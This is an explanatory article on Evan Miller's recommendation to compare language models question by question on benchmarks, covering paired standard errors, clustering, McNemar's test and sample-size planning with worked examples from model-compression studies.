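# Evan Miller on comparing language models question by question

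## What Miller recommends and why the total scores are not enough

People who build or buy large language models compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which every model is scored. The results usually appear as a table of overall scores, with the highest score on each benchmark in bold. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) objected to this "highest number is best" habit because people who print a winner in bold do not necessarily test whether its lead could be luck. When two models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, then judging the average difference by how much the differences vary. This average equals the gap between the two overall scores, but its margin of error is usually smaller than the one calculated from the overall scores alone.

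Evan Miller worked on A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to different visitors, before turning to benchmarks. In *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (2010), Miller calculated that if an experimenter checks the result after every visitor and stops as soon as it looks significant, a useless change can seem to have an effect 26.1% of the time, instead of the advertised 5%. Miller studied physics, spent a few years in an economics doctoral program, worked as a statistics engineer at Eppo, and wrote the benchmark paper at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's blog post *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (November 19, 2024) explains the argument in plain language. Besides the question-by-question comparison, Miller recommends computing a standard error for every average score, adjusting it when questions come in related groups, reducing chance variation by sampling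 several answers per question or using the model's answer probabilities, and calculating in advance whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect the gap of interest.

The criticism was fair at the time. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) has since noticed more error bars in AI developers' charts, but most aren't clearly labeled and capture the true value only about 68% of the time.

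### What the error bars measure

A question score is what a model earns on one question, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or the average if the model answers several times. The overall score is the average of the question scores. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, hypothetical population of unseen questions, which Anthropic calls a "question universe." The goal is to learn the average a model would earn over that whole population. The benchmark score is exact for the questions drawn but only estimates that average, because another draw would have contained somewhat easier or harder questions and produced a somewhat different score. This source of error is called question noise.

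Answer noise adds to it, because a model may answer the same question differently on different tries. Miller treats each question score as the sum of an expected score, which is the model's average over endless attempts at that question, and a random remainder. If a model solves a problem seven times in ten, its expected score is 0.7, and a single attempt scores either 1, which is 0.3 too high, or 0, which is 0.7 too low.

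The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average, from both sources together. For a model that gets 580 of 1,000 questions right, it is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, here from 54.9% to 61.1%. If someone repeated the evaluation many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The same method gives an interval for the difference between two models. When that interval excludes zero, statisticians call the difference significant at the 5% level.

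The recipe needs a fair number of questions because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks and found that nominal 95% intervals for a single model's score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

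Score correlation also matters when comparing two models. It measures how closely their scores on individual questions rise and fall together, from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relation. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for pairs of frontier models on popular benchmarks, so these models tend to fail on the same questions.

### Two comparisons with the same totals

Miller illustrates the idea with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three benchmarks. A simpler example needs only one benchmark. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions once. A gets 580 right and B gets 550, a lead of 30 questions, or 3 percentage points. Very different sets of answers could produce these totals, and two are shown below. A disagreement is a question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

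| | Case one: 40 disagreements | Case two: 430 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 545 | 350 |
| Only A right | 35 | 230 |
| Only B right | 5 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 415 | 220 |
| Unpaired standard error | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Paired standard error | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 95% interval for A's lead, paired | 1.8 to 4.2 points | −1.1 to 7.1 points |

The unpaired standard error treats the two scores as if the models had answered separate sets of questions. It depends only on the totals, so it is the same in both columns. It gives an interval from −1.3 to 7.3 points. By this measure, A's lead could easily be chance in either case.

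The paired standard error is calculated from the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The difference is zero when both models are right or both are wrong, so only the questions where they disagree help show which model is better. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either model, like a fair coin toss. Forty tosses would split 35 to 5 or more unevenly about once in 700,000 tries. With 430 tosses, one side would lead by 30 or more about one time in six. The typical lead from chance alone is the square root of the number of tosses, which is about 6 questions for 40 disagreements and about 21 for 430. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, those leads are 0.6 and 2.1 points, the paired standard errors in the table.

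Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the gain with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that the second student is better.

How much pairing helps depends on the models. If A's and B's successes were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 492 questions, and the paired standard error would be 2.2 points, no better than the unpaired one. Case two is close to that, with a score correlation of only 0.13. Case one's correlation of 0.92 is well above the 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic reported for rival frontier models. With the same totals, a correlation of 0.3 would mean about 345 disagreements and a paired standard error of about 1.9 points, while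 0.7 would mean about 148 disagreements and a standard error of about 1.2 points. A's lead is significant at the 5% level if the models disagree on at most 234 questions, which is between those two counts. So for an ordinary pair of frontier models, nobody can tell from the totals alone whether 580 against 550 is good evidence that A is better.

A reader who wants to know whether model A beats model B needs to know how much the two scores vary together. Error bars around each model's own score do not show this, even if they are the right width and clearly labeled, because they describe only how much each score might vary by itself.

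### Is a benchmark a sample at all?

All of this depends on the imagined population of questions, and one may object that nobody drew the questions from anywhere. A benchmark is a list of questions that every model answers in full, so if A gets 580 right and B gets 550, A did better on that list in both cases. On this view there is no question noise, only answer noise, and a model that always gives the same answers has no answer noise.

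Wang accepts the logic but says one may ignore question noise only if those exact questions are what matters. Wang's examples are a driving theory test whose questions are public, and important open problems, where a single solution would impress everyone despite the small sample. Most benchmarks are different because people use them to judge an ability. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52, both answering with no randomness. The number right would still vary by about 5 from one such set to the next, so a lead of 2 is no reason to expect the same winner on a new set.

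*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published later by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, names the two readings benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the listed questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as A and B do in case two if they always repeat their answers. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two and asks only that they state their choice. The choice is seldom hard in practice. Someone who writes that A is better than B at mathematics, or who picks A for next year's coding work, is making a claim about questions that are not on the list and should report the larger error.

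Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, trace the dispute to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who in 1973 described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy." Clark criticized researchers who tested people on a few particular words and then drew conclusions about all words. Two such researchers, using different selections of nouns and verbs, could reach opposite and statistically significant conclusions, and both could be wrong.

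Ball and his colleagues showed the same problem with GPT-4, now an old model. They gave it lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach," and asked how many times "mango" appeared. It answered correctly in 48.2% of 500 trials. Accuracy fell to 29.6% when they replaced the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra," and rose to 76.2% when they kept the original words but rephrased the question slightly. The ordinary margin of error on the first result, about 4 percentage points, accounts only for the random choice of lists, so Ball and his colleagues treat such a margin as a lower bound.

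Miller's assumption faces a more serious difficulty than the objection that a benchmark is just a list of questions. Even someone who cares about the wider population of questions may not have a random sample from it. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review sampled at least some of their questions randomly, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets already at hand. A confidence interval from a benchmark built this way estimates how much the result would vary with another batch of the same sort of questions. If the selection favors model A, more questions of the same sort will favor A too, and the interval will narrow around the wrong answer, even with pairing.

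The draws may also depend on one another. Miller does address this problem, using the term "clusters" for groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much clustering can affect a score's error. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that generates many variants of each grade-school math problem from a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew one problem from each of 100 templates, a small math model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the same width, and with only 10 templates it contained the true score just 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker for software tasks from the same code repository. These results are for single scores, and related questions need not increase the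 error of a paired difference by the same amount. But they show that 1,000 related questions can provide much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

### An old method in a new place

None of the statistical methods are new. Miller presents the paper as borrowing from other sciences' literature on analyzing and planning experiments, which people who write about benchmarks had largely ignored. Wang calls paired comparison "standard statistics" and checks results against the sign test. Dixon and Mood described this test in 1946, and it is the formal version of the coin-toss argument above.

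In a talk, the statistician Max Kuhn (2025) praised the spirit of the paper but thought its derivations unnecessary, and wondered aloud whether Anthropic had a statistician on staff. Kuhn thinks anyone who has sat through a lecture on the paired t-test already knows that the standard errors come out too large if the analysis ignores the correlation that the design builds into the data. Kuhn would rather fit a mixed model, a form of regression that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the differences between models, because it also handles partial credit, repeated answers and more than two models without a new formula for each design. NIST also favors mixed models, which gave narrower intervals in its tests but require more assumptions about the data.

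Kuhn criticizes the choice of tool but not the advice to compare models on each shared question. With only two models and a large set of independent questions, the simple version has a practical advantage because anyone with the question scores can compute it in a spreadsheet and check it by hand.

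## Computing the difference and its standard error

The calculation needs two columns of question scores, one for each model, with a row for every question that both models answered. Engineers often have such scores for a model before and after compression, which makes it cheaper to run, because they want to know whether it has become worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, tested a range of compressed models at Amazon. In one comparison, they ran Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. They then ran it again with its cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, stored in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per number instead of 16.

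| | Compressed version right | Compressed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 4,040 | 479 |
| Original wrong | 393 | 7,120 |

The original got 37.56% of the questions right and the compressed version 36.84%. To find out whether that gap could be chance:

1. Line up the two models' scores question by question.
2. On each question, subtract one score from the other. Here that gives 479 differences of +1, 393 of −1 and 11,160 of 0.
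3. Average the differences. The gap is 86 ÷ 12,032, or 0.71 percentage points.
4. Take the standard deviation of the differences, which is 26.9 points.
5. Divide it by the square root of the number of questions, which is about 110. The paired standard error is 0.25 points.

The gap's z-score, its distance from zero in standard errors, is 2.9, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.2 points, so the compressed version is almost certainly a little worse. The unpaired standard error is 0.62 points. An analyst with only the two overall scores would therefore get a z-score of 1.1 and an interval from −0.5 to 1.9, and would probably conclude that the compression did no harm.

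Matching the models' scores question by question can be the hardest part, because calls to a model sometimes fail. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) sent 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions to four models over paid interfaces, and only 1,350 were answered by all four. Dropping the rest does little harm if the failures are random, but it shifts the comparison toward shorter problems if the failures happen mostly on long ones.

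### Where the two formulas part

Miller's unpaired formula combines the two models' own standard errors:

unpaired SE = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

The paired formula has one more term, which comes from squaring a difference. On any question, let *a* be how far A's score is above A's average, and *b* how far B's score is above B's average. The difference between the scores is then *a* − *b* away from the average difference. Its square is *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. Averaged over all the questions, *a*² is the variance of A's scores, *b*² is the variance of B's, and *ab* is their covariance, which is positive if the models tend to do well on the same questions. So:

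variance of the differences = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

The paired standard error is the square root of the variance of the per-question score differences divided by the number of questions. The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance between the two models' scores. Answer noise adds nothing to this covariance, because the randomness in one model's answer to a question is independent of the randomness in the other's. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error only because the two models tend to do well on the same questions and badly on the same questions.

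Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. That allows a version for readers who have two standard errors and the score correlation *r*, but no question scores:

paired SE = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × *r* × SE(A) × SE(B) )

In the Llama comparison, the standard errors are 0.441 and 0.440 points and the correlation is about 0.85, which again gives a standard error of 0.25 points for the difference. The correlation has to come from the same scores as the standard errors. Suppose two models' expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. If each model answers every question once and each answer is marked right or wrong, the correlation between their actual scores is only 0.17, because noise in the answers raises each model's variance but does not change the covariance.

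If both models have the same variance *V* and their scores have correlation *r*, the variance of the differences is 2*V* × (1 − *r*), compared with 2*V* for unpaired scores, so pairing cuts the variance by a fraction *r*. In an example where both variances are 1/12 and the correlation is 0.5, Miller mistakenly says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The covariance is 1/24, and subtracting it twice from 1/6 leaves 1/12, so the reduction is a half. One of Miller's invented results for Galleon and Dreadnought doesn't fit the formula either. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points with a correlation of 0.64 give a paired standard error of 2.6 points, but Miller reports 2.1. The formulas are right, and the HumanEval difference is not significant with either number.

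### How much correlation to expect

The correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 that Anthropic reported for frontier models would cut the standard error by 16% to 45%, which is as good as having 1.4 to 3.3 times as many questions. Anthropic published the range without a table of data, but later measurements agree with it fairly well. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the paired differences is about the same as the variance of one model's scores. Since the unpaired variance is about twice that, the typical correlation must be near 0.5. Kotawala made 40 comparisons among five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An unpaired analysis would have needed 1.3 to 5.4 times as many questions to be as precise, with a median of 2.15.

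A gain of this size does not always change the conclusion. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Pairing reduced the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, which implies a correlation of a little over a third between the models' scores. Before correction for multiple comparisons, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly under the unpaired test and five under the paired test.

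Two versions of one model usually have a much higher correlation than two different models. The Llama model with the compressed cache has the same weights as the original, and so the same strengths and gaps. Rounding errors tend to change an answer only where the model was nearly undecided between two options. Different models also find some of the same questions hard, which Wang attributes to similar training data and methods, but each has gaps that the other lacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with a different measure, the share of questions both models get wrong on which they give the same answer. This share averaged 0.6 across the models on the HELM leaderboard and was 0.97 for two Meta models, one of them built on a close relative of the other. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture, were similar in size, or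 were more accurate.

Kotawala's figures for the ten best open models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard show how much correlation affects the standard error. Neighbors on the leaderboard had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 when they came from the same family, while some from different families had 0.45 to 0.49. The model calme-3.2-78b led its sibling calme-3.1-78b by 1.18 points, and Reflection-70B led Arcee-Blitz by 1.88. The smaller lead is the stronger evidence because the siblings disagreed on only 364 questions, which makes their gap 7.5 standard errors. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz disagreed on 3,134 questions, so their gap is 4.0 standard errors.

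The correlation between two models' scores can also change with the test setup. When Kübler and colleagues had Llama write out its answers to the same MMLU-Pro questions, compressing the cache changed 15.5% of the scores, up from 7.2% in the comparison above. That makes the paired standard error nearly 50% larger. An analyst should therefore calculate the correlation from the scores being compared, not borrow it from another setup.

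If one of the models is guessing, the correlation can drop to zero and pairing gains nothing, because luck is unrelated to which questions the other model finds hard. Kübler and colleagues found an example when they tested a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. It scored 11% on MMLU-Pro, down from the original's 53%, apparently because of a bug in the software that ran it, and its correlation with the original was about 0.01. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the broken model scored 26.5%, close to pure guessing, and the correlation was about −0.03. A negative correlation makes the paired interval wider than the unpaired one, though only slightly here, where the standard errors were 1.88 points paired and 1.85 unpaired. The paired interval is still the correct one, and choosing whichever is narrower would understate the error.

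### Only the disagreements count

For right-or-wrong scores, the coin-toss argument gives the same answer using only the questions on which the models disagree. The two Llama versions disagreed on 872 questions, so chance alone would typically produce a lead of about 30. The original led by 86, which is 2.9 times as much.

The psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced this test in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947) for percentages that come from the same people or items. Its usual form is the square of the lead divided by the number of disagreements. Here 86² ÷ 872 is 8.5, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, and the square root of 8.5 is again 2.9. McNemar's test differs from Miller's formula only in calculating the standard error as if the models were equally good, which hardly matters for small gaps. Deleting every question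 on which the models agree would also leave the z-score at 2.9, because the gap would grow to 9.9 points and its standard error to 3.4.

When the models disagree on few questions, or the result is close to the threshold, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Kotawala gives an example from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, where Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B disagreed on 544 questions and split them 295 to 249. The p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good) is 0.049 with McNemar's approximation and 0.054 with the exact calculation, so a claim that depends on the choice between them is weak.

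A large number of disagreements does not by itself show that a model has become worse. Across all six benchmarks in the study by Kübler and colleagues, compressing the cache of the 8-billion-parameter Llama changed 9.0% of the scores, and a different FP8 compression, applied to the model itself, changed 8.7%. With the cache compressed, the original scored higher in 1,241 of the disagreements and lower in 1,042. With the model itself compressed, the original scored higher in 1,095 and lower in 1,106, so there was no sign of harm. A rule that rejects any model with more than 5% of its scores changed would have rejected both.

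To see how the test responds to harmless changes, Kübler and colleagues ran the uncompressed Llama four more times on the same 25,282 questions. They repeated the identical command, changed the software, used one processor instead of eight, and switched to an older type of chip. They had turned off random sampling, so in theory none of this should affect the answers. But between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped, because computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. In the plain repeat, 328 of the 331 flips were in the mathematics benchmark. The flips went about equally in both directions, and the test raised no false alarm.

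Four reruns without a false alarm are weak evidence, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that result about 81% of the time. The paper's simulations are more convincing, because each test's false-alarm rate stayed at about 5% or below across 1,000 simulated experiments per setting. But the paper combines the benchmarks in three ways (pooling all the disagreements, looking at the largest single drop, and merging the separate p-values) and flags a model if any one of the three is significant. That rule can push the overall false-alarm rate above 5%, to 15% in the worst case.

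Their smallest detection needs the same caution. Compressing the cache of the 70-billion-parameter Llama lowered its score by 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, with the disagreements split 453 to 395. The p-value was 0.025 for the pooled test, 0.046 for the largest drop and 0.076 for the merged p-values. These tests are one-sided. They count only declines, which makes sense when checking a compressed model for damage. A two-sided test, the normal choice for comparing two rival models, would give a pooled p-value of about 0.05. The 0.3-point drop is therefore a borderline finding, though an unpaired analysis, with a standard error of about 0.5 points, would not have detected it. The evidence for the 0.79-point drop in the smaller model is far stronger, with a pooled p-value of 0.00002.

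McNemar's test applies only to right-or-wrong scores. The five steps above also work when a benchmark gives partial credit, or when each model answers every question several times and the question score is an average. Converting these scores into wins and losses loses information. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama with a 4-bit version on TruthfulQA, scoring each answer by how closely it matched a correct one. The p-value was 0.00001 when they kept the size of each difference and 0.023 when they counted only which version scored higher.

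### When questions come in groups

All the standard errors so far assume that the questions are independent. When they come in clusters, Miller adjusts the paired standard error. For each question, take the difference between the models' scores and subtract the average difference. Add up the results within each cluster, square each cluster's total, add the squares together, take the square root, and divide by the number of questions:

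clustered paired SE = (1/*n*) × √( sum over clusters of (sum within the cluster of (difference − average difference))² )

If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative amounts tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary paired standard error. If one model does unusually well on a whole passage, the amounts add up instead. With clustered questions, the shortcut using two standard errors and a correlation is exact only if the correlation is also between cluster totals.

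Miller measured the effect of clustering on single-model scores, using Anthropic's models on two reading-comprehension benchmarks (DROP and RACE-H) and on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the clustered to the unclustered standard error gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

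| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

An analyst can't multiply a paired standard error by these ratios, because clustering may affect the difference between two scores less or more than it affects either score. The effect may be smaller because subtracting the scores removes whatever makes a passage hard for both models. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters and compared neighboring models on the leaderboard. In the median pair, clustering raised the paired standard error by 37%, and in two of the nine pairs it had no effect. But much of calme-2.4-rys-78b's 6.6-point lead over Reflection-70B came from particular subjects, and there clustering multiplied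 the standard error by 5.6, reducing the lead from about 15 standard errors to 2.6.

The mixed models that Kuhn and NIST prefer can also handle clusters, but they are easy to set up wrongly. Mandujano Reyes first fitted one that accounted for differences between subjects but not between individual questions. Its standard error for the gap between two language models was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired analysis gives. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from simple subtraction.

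Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on how the benchmark was built. Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the builders drew as a block, such as a passage together with its questions. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro are a fixed list, so someone comparing the models on only those subjects has no reason to cluster by subject. Anyone who expects the lead to carry over to other subjects does have a reason to, but 14 clusters are few for a formula that relies on averaging over many.

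## Planning a comparison that can detect the gap

Before running a benchmark, an analyst can estimate how small a gap it is likely to detect. The estimate has to allow for false positives, where equally good models show a significant difference, and misses, where one model really is better but the difference is not significant. Testing at the 5% level limits the probability of a false positive to 5%. Power is the probability of avoiding a miss, and it rises with the size of the true gap. Analysts usually choose 80% power and calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true gap that the comparison would detect 80% of the time.

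The smallest gap a comparison can detect with 80% power is 2.8 times its paired standard error. An observed lead is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were that size, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold half the time, so power would be only 50%. An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value one time in five, so a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors gives 80% power. The comparison of Llama with its compressed version had a standard error of 0.25 points, so it could detect a gap of about 0.7 points, roughly the size of the drop it found. A smaller true gap can still produce a significant result, but less than 80% of the time.

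### The sample-size formula

Miller uses the same reasoning to find how many independent questions a paired comparison needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²(A) ÷ *K*(A) + *σ*²(B) ÷ *K*(B)) ÷ *δ*²

- *δ* is the gap to detect, written as a fraction, so 3 points is 0.03.
- *ω*² is the question noise: the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' expected scores.
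- *σ*²(A) and *σ*²(B) are the variances of the two models' answer noise when they answer once.
- *K*(A) and *K*(B) are the numbers of answers each model gives to each question.

The gap is squared, so detecting one half as large takes four times as many questions. If the benchmark already exists and *n* is fixed, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect instead:

*δ* = 2.8 × √( (*ω*² + *σ*²(A) ÷ *K*(A) + *σ*²(B) ÷ *K*(B)) ÷ *n* )

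Anthropic notes that this may show a benchmark is not worth running on a particular pair of models. When questions come in clusters, the three variances need the same kind of adjustment as the standard error.

Kotawala tested the method on real scores from three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. For each pair, Kotawala calculated the number of questions needed for 80% power, drew that many questions at random 1,000 times, and ran McNemar's test on each draw. The test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the draws. The paper does, however, wrongly describe Miller's formula as unpaired.

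Kotawala also warns against multiplying a sample size based on one model's variance by one minus the correlation. This shortcut leaves out the other model's variance and halves the answer. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions instead of 1,028, and power drops to about 51%.

Before seeing any results, the planner should set the gap to the smallest difference that would affect a decision. Putting the observed gap into the formula afterwards gives no information beyond the p-value, because the result depends only on how many standard errors the gap was, which also determines the p-value.

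### A slip in Miller's examples

Miller's examples use two models whose expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Miller reuses the mistaken variance of 1/9 for the paired differences. To detect a 3-point gap with no answer noise, Miller calculates 7.85 × (1/9) ÷ 0.03², or 969 questions. The correct variance of 1/12 gives 727 questions.

The slip also affects an example with 198 questions and an answer noise of 1/6 for each model. Miller says raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, but the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8. As of February 2026, he had not posted a revised version of the paper. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the incorrect figures.

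Miller concluded from the figure of 969 that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. The corrected figure suggests that fewer would be enough, but both calculations assume that the models' answers have no randomness. That assumption affects the result far more than the error in the 969 figure does. If each model answers every question once and is marked right or wrong, the same example needs 3,634 questions, and a benchmark of 1,000 can detect only gaps of 5.7 points or more.

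### Repeated answers make pairing work better

Answer noise lowers the correlation that pairing relies on, and averaging several answers to each question raises it again. The table shows this for Miller's example, using the corrected variance.

| Answers per question | Score correlation | Detectable gap, 198 questions, unpaired | Detectable gap, 198 questions, paired | Questions needed for a 3-point gap, paired |
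|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 14.1 points | 12.9 points | 3,634 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 11.5 points | 10.0 points | 2,181 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 10.0 points | 8.1 points | 1,454 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 8.9 points | 6.8 points | 1,018 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 8.1 points | 5.7 points | 727 |

Pairing reduces the variance by only a sixth with one answer per question, but by about 42% with ten. Repeated answers also reduce the variance more in a paired comparison, by up to 80%, than in an unpaired one, by up to two-thirds. Miller suggests adding answers until the remaining answer noise is much smaller than the question noise, because further answers then reduce the variance very little.

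Adding new questions is still better than collecting more answers to the same ones, if the planner can get them. In the table, detecting a 3-point gap takes 3,634 answers from each model at one answer per question, but 10,180 at ten. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, found the same pattern when they compared two ways for a model to search the web before answering. They tested three designs, each using about 34 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search. It was 1.18 with 298 questions and three searches each, and 1.54 with 174 questions, two searches each and five answers per search. When they compared dollar costs instead, it was unclear whether more questions were better than more answers. The study covers only one comparison and one family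 of models.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, an evaluator can avoid answer noise without repeated sampling by using the probability the model gives the correct option as the question score. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) proposes giving both models the same random numbers as they write. Miller's formula treats the two models' answer noise as independent, but sharing random numbers can cancel some of that noise in the score difference, so a reliable comparison needs fewer samples.

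### Lowering the temperature does not help

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely word, which removes most answer noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeated answers unless the evaluator wants to know how the model performs at the lower temperature.

Suppose a model's expected scores on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so an expected score of 0.7 becomes 1 and an expected score of 0.3 becomes 0. The variance from randomness in the answers falls from 1/6 to 0, but the variance of the expected scores rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by asking each question several times. The average score can also change. If the expected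 scores are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it rises from 67% to 75%.

Measurements support the warning. Wang compared models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can follow what code does. Answer noise was larger than question noise at 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but total noise was about the same at both temperatures. Ning and colleagues gave a model identical search results at temperatures of 0.7 and zero. The share of repeated answers that disagreed fell from 14.3% at 0.7 to 3.4% at zero, but the standard error of the comparison barely changed, from 2.36 points to 2.38.

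### How much noise real comparisons have

Miller's variances are invented, but anyone planning a comparison can find realistic ones in Wang's large study of model pairs, last revised in October 2026. Wang measured question noise and answer noise separately for each pair, sometimes using about 1,000 answers per question. In paired comparisons at ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1, answer noise was usually larger than question noise.

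HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows what this means in practice. Wang's table gives the lead that one model needs for the result to be significant:

| Method | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points |
| Paired | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap has to be about 43% larger than these thresholds, or roughly 16 points unpaired, 11 paired, and 3 to 6 paired and averaged.

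The gain can be even greater when the models are closely related. Wang also measured 150 training checkpoints, saved versions of models still in training, on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the paired standard error was 1.9 points, and question noise alone accounted for just 0.22. Ten answers per task would reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points and the minimum detectable effect from 5.3 points to 1.8. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they ignore clustering among tasks from the same code repository.

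Planners without such data can use Wang's rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is about the same as one model's own. This amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5.

Wang explains the pattern by assuming that two equally good models have the same expected score on each question, and that many of those expected scores are close to 0 or 1. If the overall accuracy is *p*, these assumptions predict that the differences have a variance of *p* × (1 − *p*), equal to the variance of one model's right-or-wrong scores. In Miller's example, the scores are evenly spread, so there is more answer noise than Wang's assumptions predict, and the paired standard error is 29% larger than the rule predicts.

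The rule gives a more realistic test of the advice to write at least 1,000 questions. With one answer per question, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,180 questions if the models score around 50%, but only about 785 if they score around 90%. A benchmark of 1,000 questions can detect a gap of 4.4 points at scores around 50% and 2.7 points at scores around 90%. Many benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are much smaller. Wang notes that Terminal-Bench, for example, has fewer than 100 tasks. With 100 tasks and scores around 50%, the minimum detectable effect is 14 points. Some people accept such small benchmarks because nobody can guess the answers to hard tasks. Wang replies that the usual statistical standards apply once models start solving some of the tasks.

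The rule fails when models are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, and it overstates the error for two versions of one model.

Planners who want to estimate question noise and answer noise separately need several answers per question from an earlier run. The obvious estimate of question noise, the variance of the averaged differences, is badly biased upward because an average of five answers still contains a fifth of the answer noise. Using five answers per question on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that this estimate was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting each model's answer noise divided by its number of answers corrects the bias.

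Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. Wang imagines one model that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, and a second that solves every problem one time in ten. Their averages are 50% and 10%. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, as with formal proofs, the second model will eventually solve every problem, while the first will still solve only half. Repeated answers give a more precise estimate of average performance, but the user doesn't always care about the average.

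### Planning from the disagreement rate

When scores are simply right or wrong, one number can replace all the variances. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapted a classical formula to the testing of compressed models:

minimum detectable effect ≤ 2.8 × √( disagreement rate ÷ number of questions )

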